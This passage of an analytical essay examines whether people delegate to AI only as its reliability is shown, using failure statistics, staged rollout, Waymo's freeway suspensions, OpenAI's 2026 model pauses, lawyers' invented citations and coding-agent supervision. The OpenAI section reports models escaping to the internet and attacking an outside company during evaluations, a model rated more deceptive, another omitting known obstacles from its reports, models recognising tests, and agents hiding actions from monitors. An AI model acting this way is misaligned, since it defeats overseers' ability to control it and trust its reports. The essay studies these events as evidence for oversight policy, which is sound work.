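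A deployer may rely on experience rather than a statistician's advice. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev tested how experience affects choices by asking students to choose between pairs of gambles. Some students read the odds, while others had to learn them by pressing buttons on a computer. Each press showed one outcome, and students could press as many times as they liked before making a choice that counted.

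In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled the outcomes. The samplers typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, and someone who tried the gamble seven times had a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. The samplers also gave more weight to what they had seen recently.

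So people underweighted the rare event partly because many had not encountered it. A manager whose agent has worked perfectly for a year is in much the same position, except that the chance of failure is far below 10%. The comparison has limits, since the participants were students playing for small stakes, and a firm's managers can also consult engineers and read about other firms' accidents.

News of an accident can cause the opposite mistake, though. In October 2025, when a Waymo allegedly ran over a well-known cat in San Francisco, some people wanted the company's cars off the road. A column in Semafor argued that the outrage would have been milder if a human had been driving. Slotkin cites research on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A deployer may trust a system too much until its first publicised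 failure and too little afterwards, even though the failure rate hasn't changed.

### Evidence that doesn't wait for a disaster

Defenders of the second premise can reply that, besides counting disasters, sensible engineers study near misses, run stress tests and simulations, and use what they already know about a system. Each of these methods can provide evidence much faster than the rule of three suggests, but each requires an extra assumption.

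Near misses are more common than accidents, so their rate is easier to measure. If 1 near miss in 100 turns into a disaster, a deployer can show a disaster rate below 1 in 500,000 by showing a near-miss rate below 1 in 5,000. That takes 15,000 tasks without a near miss, rather than 1.5 million without a disaster. Waymo's freeway incidents are a good example of this method. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but the incidents were enough for it to stop freeway service across the country and for California to ban it.

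But the deployer must assume a ratio of near misses to disasters, and Waymo's figures show that such a ratio can differ greatly between human drivers and an automated system. By Waymo's benchmark, about 1 in 18 injury crashes among human drivers is serious or fatal, compared with 1 in 61 of Waymo's. A deployer who applied the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious or fatal ones, but there were three. The error here was to overestimate the danger, but the same method would underestimate it for a system that makes few small errors and occasional enormous ones.

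The method also fails if disasters happen without the usual warnings. Cruise's cars had blocked fire scenes and hit a bus before October 2023, but those incidents did not suggest that a car might drag an injured pedestrian while pulling over.

Stress tests save time by concentrating on difficult situations. Suppose a system fails only in situations that arise once in 1,000 tasks. A tester who creates those situations deliberately needs 1,500 trials without a failure to support a bound of 1 failure in 500,000 tasks, because each trial stands in for 1,000 ordinary tasks. The tester must assume that the list of dangerous situations is complete and that the estimate of how often each one occurs is correct.

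People are not very good at listing the situations in which a machine is likely to fail. Liu told Zipper that about 95% of the situations in which autonomous vehicles crash or give up control are routine for humans. A tester who tried only the situations that humans find hard would miss most of these.

Stress tests are much better at exposing a bad system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a physical track, so no member of the public had to be on the road. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous situations.

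Simulation can generate far more driving than a test track. *TeraSim* (2025) ran the same system's planning software through about 6,000 simulated episodes and estimated one crash every 240 miles, which is encouragingly close to the later result. But the simulator gave the software the exact position of every object, so it could not reveal crashes caused by misreading a sensor. A simulation also has to assume that its streets, road users and sensors behave like real ones. A modest error in those assumptions hardly matters when a system crashes every few hundred miles, but it could greatly distort the estimated rate of a failure that happens once in 100 million miles.

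To study deaths directly, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that Waymo would prevent many of the deaths humans cause. But because the study began with human crashes, it can't reveal the kinds of deaths that only a self-driving car would cause.

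Prior knowledge can make a short record sufficient. The rule of three uses only the number of tasks, but a deployer may also know how similar systems have performed, or that the software physically cannot make a payment above $100. Suppose the deployer thinks the system in the $2 example fails either once in 100,000 tasks or once in a million. If it thinks the two rates are equally likely, the expected harm is $5.50 per task before the trial and $5.10 after 20,000 clean tasks, so it shouldn't delegate at either point. If it is 90% sure of the lower rate, the expected harm is $1.90 before the trial and about $1.76 after, so delegation is worthwhile at both points.

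The 20,000 tasks don't change either decision. Both depend on the deployer's starting belief, so the deployer needs a good reason for it, such as records from comparable systems. To use those records, the deployer must assume that the new system resembles the others in the ways that cause rare failures.

The example also shows that a deployer doesn't have to wait for 95% confidence, which is a convention for drawing conclusions and doesn't account for the harm from delay. Semafor cites a 2017 RAND study which found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than humans, rather than waiting for much better ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This is a strong argument for accepting some uncertainty when the existing alternative kills people, but it still requires some evidence that the early cars are safer than human drivers.

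Developers get much of this evidence before deployers do, and deployers may never get it. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and a spokesman for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Zipper that there wasn't enough data to draw any conclusions about Tesla's or Zoox's services. A bank that licenses an AI agent can count the agent's failures in its own operations, but it can't see near misses at other banks unless the developer shares them. The developer has a commercial reason to share the results that make its system look reliable.

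## Whether staged rollout ties authority to evidence

Staged rollout lets a company limit the harm from failures while it learns how often an AI system fails. If companies follow this method, short track records are a weaker objection to the claim that delegation will stay in step with reliability, because companies don't need to know the failure rate at the start.

### The procedure and the stakes

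In a staged rollout, the deployer first limits who may use the system, which tasks it may do and how much harm a single failure can cause. Before each stage starts, the deployer writes down the result required to move to the next one. During the stage, it monitors the system closely enough to notice failures and keeps the ability to reverse the rollout, for example by retaining staff who can still do the work.

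Suppose again that delegating a task gains the deployer $2 and that the deployer pays for all the harm. Delegation pays if the loss from a failure, *L*, is less than $2 divided by the failure rate. By the rule of three, *n* clean tasks support an upper bound of 3/*n* on that rate, so they justify a possible loss of up to

*L* = $2 × *n*/3

| Clean tasks so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Largest loss the record justifies | Time needed at 1,000 tasks a day |
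|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 50 | $100 | about 4 hours |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | $1,000 | a day and a half |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | about $13,000 | 20 days |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $100,000 | 5 months |
| 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 | $1 million | 4 years |

An employee should check the first 150 results, because until then no record supports even the $100 limit. After that, the system can handle small amounts alone.

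If the deployer raises the limit in proportion to the number of tasks completed without failure, the first failure costs at most a third of what the deployer has gained by then. For example, a failure after 20,000 tasks costs at most about $13,000, and the deployer has already gained $40,000. This holds however unreliable the system is, which is the best argument for the method. After the failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the deployer should cut the limit to about $8,400.

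But this protection covers only one failure at a time. If a faulty data feed makes 500 payments of $13,000 go wrong in a day, the loss is $6.5 million, so the deployer also needs a limit on the system's total daily losses. A record of small payments justifies allowing larger ones only if the system fails no more often on the larger payments.

Writing down the required result in advance makes it harder to explain away a failure. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 1 in 6,700, which gives it a 5% chance of completing 20,000 tasks without a failure. If its team can restart the count after each failure without making the system more reliable, the chance of passing within four attempts is 19%. A rule written beforehand can allow for this by requiring a longer failure-free run after each failed attempt.

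The count of clean tasks applies only to one version of the system doing one kind of task. If the developer replaces the model every 60 days, a deployer with 1,000 tasks a day can record at most 60,000 clean tasks on each version. That record justifies risking a loss of up to $40,000, so the deployer can't reach the $1 million stage, however good the system is. Twenty-five such deployers could reach it within 60 days if they pooled their records, including failures.

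The strictest response to an update is to restart the agent's record from zero. The deployer can also run the new version on the 20,000 tasks the old one handled, without letting it act, and compare its answers with the correct ones. This catches new faults in familiar work but can miss faults in unfamiliar situations. A new task may have no old cases to test on. An agent that has handled 20,000 refunds keeps its record for refunds but starts from zero on supplier invoices.

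### What economic models recommend

Economists disagree about how fast to adopt a technology with uncertain harms, and much of the disagreement is about how people learn of those harms. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), model an economy whose sectors can each switch to a technology that is more productive but might cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

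Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should gradually adopt a technology that could cause a disaster, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly. A single rule for all sectors helps but generally isn't enough, which supports stricter limits in the sectors where a disaster would do the most harm.

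Joshua Gans objects in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn only from real use, they learn little by waiting. Gans finds that faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals the harms sooner, and that the case for it is stronger if adoption is reversible.

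The rule of three fits Gans's assumption, since the count rises with tasks rather than with months. But his conclusion suits a $100 refund better than a deleted database, which may be impossible to restore. A staged rollout combines the two recommendations by using the system early to learn from it and delaying the uses that can't be undone.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, examines which rules would lead developers to make good choices when the harm to outsiders is uncertain. In its analysis, neither a regulator's approval nor compulsory testing is enough alone. Combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome if tests are cheap, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they might do. Testing can screen out a system whose harm would exceed the developer's assets, and liability gives the developer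 a reason to reduce the smaller harms that remain.

The assumption that testing is cheap is hard to meet when failures are rare. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it, which depends on scarce human time. They expect firms to deploy systems that nobody can afford to verify, because each firm keeps the gains while others share the risk. In their view, using AI to check AI doesn't solve this, because the checker may miss the same errors.

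Their argument depends heavily on people continuing to do the checking. A loss limit avoids some of this checking, since ordinary software can block every payment above $100 without judging whether it is correct. But when the deployer wants to raise the limit, it has to count failures, and noticing them still takes the effort of checking.

### Waymo's steps and its return to freeways

Waymo has expanded by city and by type of road, and has removed the human driver in steps. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). It began expanding from San Francisco down the Peninsula in stages in August 2024, reaching Mountain View in June 2025 and San Jose that November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which areas Waymo's permit covers, and later in November 2025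 it allowed the company to drive in the whole Bay Area and most of Southern California.

Waymo took longer to offer freeway rides. Ta Nea's *ΗΠΑ* (2025) reports that it began intensive freeway testing in 2023 and carried its own employees first. In November 2025 it began offering freeway rides to some members of the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* describes how a reporter tried to request a freeway ride in Los Angeles but could not.

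This sequence is close to the procedure described above. Waymo had good reason for caution, since crashes at freeway speeds do more harm. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, also noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. A year later, the cars failed in those two situations. Waymo said that safety would guide each expansion, but press accounts of the launch give no figure that the cars had to reach first.

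Waymo can restrict its fleet quickly. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars detected a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept driving. The same day, Waymo barred its whole fleet from driving in more of the conditions that could lead cars onto flooded, higher-speed roads, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. A recall of 3,791 vehicles followed. The new limits did not prevent cars in Atlanta from driving into floodwater a month later, and Waymo suspended service there and in three Texas cities.

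Waymo suspended freeway rides in the same week of May. Seven of its cars had driven between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on May 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that one passenger's videos of such a ride spread widely before the company acted. Waymo replied that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That figure covers all construction zones, so it doesn't show how well the cars handled the ones on freeways.

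Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen cases of its vehicles entering closed work zones. After changing the software and testing it in simulation, the company returned to freeways on July 29, first in Phoenix and then in the other cities. It promised to monitor the return closely, but *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* mentions no result that would determine when freeway driving could resume in the next city.

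Waymo also expanded its California service area in August (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). At the time, it was trying to double its paid rides to a million a week by the end of the year. A growth target with a deadline works against opening each new stage only when results support it. Freeways matter commercially because they lead to airports, which Koopman, the engineering professor, calls "a huge fraction of the value" for Waymo (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

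The fix did not prevent further incidents. The Route 101 incident came on November 5, and the next day another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. When the DMV imposed its freeway ban on November 11, it said these incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after the company had made corrections, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

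Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets as well, although California's order didn't require it to. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. In effect, Waymo has gone back a stage on freeways and kept its city service running. The DMV can order a partial retreat like this under rules it adopted in April, according to Freedom Bunker. In 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether.

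Waymo kept the power to pull back to an earlier stage and used it several times. The weak point was the July return to a stage the cars had already failed, because Waymo both made the repair and judged whether it was good enough. This time the DMV will judge, and it wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It has not yet set the standard they must meet to pass.

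The early stages also put other people at risk. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the sociologist Brian Wynne's description of technology as a large-scale experiment conducted in real time. The workers on Route 101 had not agreed to take part in such an experiment. The article also warns that each company keeps what it learns to itself, so a rival may have to discover the same fault on another road.

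### OpenAI's releases and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, written before the company's troubles of 2026, defines levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each one. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

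OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, the company gave the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities at first, and a wider group of defenders was to follow.

The restrictions on dangerous tasks were therefore much tighter than those on users. When many people use a model, a few days can still produce a long record, perhaps of millions of tasks. But somebody has to notice the failures, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened.

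A staged release could not have prevented that break-in, because it happened during an evaluation. One of the models involved had never been released, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI says later tests showed that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have stopped the attack. If so, the company protected the public from its models better during ordinary use than during its own experiments. A staged rollout should start where a failure can do the least harm, but OpenAI's tests gave agents difficult hacking tasks behind inadequate barriers.

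OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run that used tools. The company paused training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. During this time it wrote stricter standards for isolating and monitoring its models. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

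After the September escape during training, OpenAI paused again, for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. Having agents attempt escapes is a better test than waiting for the next one, though it can find only the routes that the agents try.

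| Decision | What prompted it | Criterion | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra, August | Internal test results | Critical threshold, set beforehand | OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | Hugging Face break-in and early results on Astra | Standards written afterwards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A model's escape to the internet | Repairs and escape tests chosen afterwards | OpenAI |
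| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worse results on safety tests | An internal bar, not reported as a number | OpenAI |
| California bars Waymo from freeways, November | Cars in closed lanes | Imminent hazard to public safety | DMV |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but test results stopped it before any customer could use it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

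Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 lapses less often or less seriously than GPT-6.1, or whether OpenAI accepted a lower standard.

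Test results may be weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. By the rule of three, it would take 300 such tests without an attempt to put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than at work, even thousands of tests without a failure are weak evidence of how often it will fail for customers.

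OpenAI's procedure has since become more like a staged rollout. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

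When OpenAI let outsiders look for flaws, two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Restraint before and after incidents

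Optimists can fairly say that these companies held back even when they had something to lose. OpenAI gave up a product launch, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. It also accepts that its tighter restrictions make GPT-6.2 less useful than GPT-6 for legitimate security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Waymo gave up freeway rides in states where no regulator had told it to.

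Sceptics can point out that both of OpenAI's training pauses followed a model's escape, and both of Waymo's freeway suspensions followed cars entering closed lanes. Even the evaluation that GPT-6 Astra passed grew out of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI got its evidence partly through harm to an outside company.

The best evidence for the optimists is that OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 in response to test results. But it slowed Astra about three weeks after the break-in became public, and shelved GPT-6.1 about a week after the September escape. It's hard to know whether OpenAI would have been as strict without those incidents. A company holding back a profitable model under a published rule, with no recent scandal, would be much stronger evidence.

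Stopping after an incident doesn't necessarily mean a staged rollout has failed, because early stages exist partly to reveal faults before they do much harm. Waymo's first freeway suspension was therefore a reasonable use of the method. The test that led to the July break-in was not, because OpenAI had failed to limit what its agents could do to outsiders. Neither was Waymo's return to freeways before the November incidents, because the company already knew about the fault and had too little evidence that the repair worked.

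## Whether people hold back when errors cost them

The third premise of the optimistic argument is that people delegate less to an AI system when they will pay for its errors and know roughly how often it makes them. Lawyers' work provides something close to a direct test. A lawyer who signs a brief answers to the court for every citation in it, whatever tool produced the text, and the tool's developer pays no part of the fine. To check a citation, a lawyer can look up the case in a legal database within minutes.

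### Lawyers who cite invented cases

American lawyers got a clear warning in June 2023, when the judge in Mata v. Avianca fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

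Many others have since made the same mistake. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions worldwide, nearly all of which find or imply that someone relied on material an AI system invented. It held 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 12 it held 2,184, according to Vaquill AI, a legal data company that analysed the database's download file. People representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases, so the table counts lawyers separately.

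| Period | All US cases | US cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 256 |
| 2026, to October 12 | about 920 | 361 |

The July figures and the earlier totals come from Langham (2026), *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. The other lawyer figures are Vaquill AI's, and the last total is its October count minus the earlier years. The monthly rate of lawyers' cases in 2026 is more than twice that of 2025. Within 2026 the rate has changed little, from about 37 a month until late July to about 41 a month afterwards. Late additions to the database make that comparison less precise, but the increase is far smaller than the fifteenfold jump from 2024 to 2025.

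The number of lawyers caught making errors with AI can rise without the average lawyer becoming more careless. Suppose 100,000 lawyers draft with AI in one year and courts catch 200 of them. If 300,000 do so the next year and courts catch 400, the rate falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 750. Vaquill AI points out that the real rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

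Detection has probably improved too, because lawyers now have more reason to check their opponents' citations. The ABA Journal reports that judges now admonish lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in opposing filings, and that in at least two cases they refused such lawyers fees or relief. But many fakes must still go unnoticed, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

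Better tools haven't solved the problem either. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites research showing that the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models. In Demir's own test, models had to choose which of several legal holdings a court had cited, or answer that none fitted. On the 1,670 questions where the right holding was missing, six generative models chose a wrong one between 38% and 86% of the time. With tools like these, a large increase in use will produce more invented citations even if most lawyers check their work. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so 361 cases amount to one for every 3,600 lawyers.

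### What a careless lawyer risks

The usual penalty is small. Only 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is $3,000. In Langham's figures, which include people representing themselves, the share of cases with fines fell from 19% in 2025 (97 of 524) to 9% in the first seven months of 2026 (58 of 668), though some of the 2026 cases may still end in a fine.

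The largest penalties have grown, though. One lawyer's misuse of AI in Oregon led to about $110,000 in sanctions and costs, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a $30,000 fine, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*. Another appeals panel only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*). A lawyer who misuses AI can therefore expect a modest fine or none, with a small chance of a very large one.

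Suppose an AI tool puts an invented case into one brief in five, and the judge or the opponent notices one time in four. A lawyer who never checks gets caught once in 20 briefs. A $3,000 fine then costs him an average of $150 per brief, while checking each brief for two hours at $300 an hour costs $600. If the fine were his only loss, he would do better not to check. Checking saves him money only if getting caught costs more than $12,000 in total, and losing a client or being suspended could easily cost that much.

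This assumes that the lawyer knows how often the tool fails. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. The second premise fails in those cases, since people can't act on a risk they don't know about. About 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Most law firms are small, but a solo lawyer also has nobody to share the checking with.

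In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York trademark case, the defendant's lawyer kept filing false citations after the judge had challenged him, so ignorance can't explain his conduct. He cited 60 cases in one brief, and 14 of them did not exist. When Judge Katherine Failla ordered him to explain himself, his response contained another false citation, and he then filed another brief that cited a nonexistent case. According to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client lost the case because of its lawyer's carelessness, so even here the lawyer who delegated the work did not bear all the consequences.

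Such persistence seems to be unusual. Pfefferkorn found only five lawyers with more than one case in her sample, although one had four within 30 days. This is consistent with sanctions changing the behavior of the lawyers who receive them, but many of the lawyers with only one case had had just a few months to reoffend.

Courts also tie the penalty to what a lawyer does after getting caught. Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that concealment and blame-shifting often made the consequences worse. In one case Vaquill AI describes, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess quickly, but it weakens the incentive to check beforehand. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts have increased sanctions because lighter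 ones had not deterred lawyers and litigants. An article in Bloomberg Government goes further and argues that sanctions have not meaningfully deterred or stopped the trend. The number of cases alone can't establish that, because there might have been many more without the sanctions.

People who represent themselves can lose their case over an invented citation, yet they appear in the database more often than lawyers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) gives the example of Joe, whose airline won't refund a $50 ticket. A lawyer would cost him $500 and an AI adviser $10, so the AI is a sensible choice even if it is often wrong. But if the court can penalise him heavily for citing cases that don't exist, and he doesn't know this, he may bring a claim that loses money on average. Making Joe pay for the error doesn't make him cautious, because he can't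 judge the risk and can't afford a lawyer.

### Users of coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents also bear many of the consequences when an agent breaks something, and their habits are easier to measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%.

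Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. According to a summary on JC AI Wiki, they interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic describes the change as "a steady accumulation of trust". The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention would not interrupt more. But interruptions may have risen partly because users who turn off approval requests can no longer refuse a bad action when the agent asks, and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also acknowledges that some people may be adjusting the default setting to suit themselves as they get to know the product.

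Habit is the other explanation. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. They could be approving that many because the requests are harmless or because they don't read most of them. The users who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because people who had a serious failure early on, such as a deleted database, may have stopped using the agent.

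Trust and habit predict different reactions to failure. Users who grant an agent authority because it has been reliable would withdraw some of it after a serious mistake, and would keep approving actions by hand where the damage would be permanent. Users acting from habit would change little in either situation. Average approval rates can't distinguish the two explanations, but an experimenter could test them by planting harmful requests among ordinary ones.

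Anthropic also argues that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder reports that Anthropic bases this partly on an estimate by METR, the AI evaluation group, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But an agent that fails at half of such tasks needs watching, so it seems sensible for users to let it do less unsupervised than it can sometimes do.

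### Companies that want more output

Company surveys show adoption growing at a moderate pace. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies expand only what has proved itself, but the profit question covered AI in general rather than agents.

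In a US Census Bureau survey of companies of all sizes, the share that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The survey doesn't measure delegation, because a company counts as a user whether it drafts emails with AI or lets an agent issue refunds. Companies that don't use AI may be cautious or may have no use for it.

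*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured as the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the study could compare each developer's output before and after, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month.

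By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. In a more cautious estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI itself. The number of reviewers had not kept up, so each had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
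| Changes that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold between early 2025 and April 2026, because the company produced more changes and left a larger share of them unreviewed. For every 100 changes it produced in early 2025, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026 it was producing 310 changes for every 100 before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer.

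The company delegated much more because reviewers ran short of time, even though its own customers would suffer from its bugs, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. Still, the company may have judged the risk correctly. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be merged. However, these measures would not reveal a rare security hole or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

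Individual reviewers remained careful. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The pressure came from the company's target, which developers helped to meet by finishing pull requests but not by studying a colleague's code. The company had set this target even though it would pay for any resulting faults.

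Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for most of it. But for the group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was below 30%.

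*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written jointly by humans and AI received no explicit review before they were closed. About two thirds of these changes came from contributors who did not own the code, and reviewers approved their changes faster and with less scrutiny than core members' changes. An outside contributor can move on after a change merges, leaving the project's maintainers to deal with its faults. If having to deal with errors made people careful, reviewers would check these contributors' changes most closely.

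### Doctors and the threat of a lawsuit

None of this evidence shows what the same people would have done if errors had cost them less. American medicine allows that comparison because many states cap the damages an injured patient can win for pain and suffering. A cap lowers what an error costs doctors and hospitals, and makes lawyers less willing to take a case. If liability makes people careful, care should get worse after a state adopts a cap.

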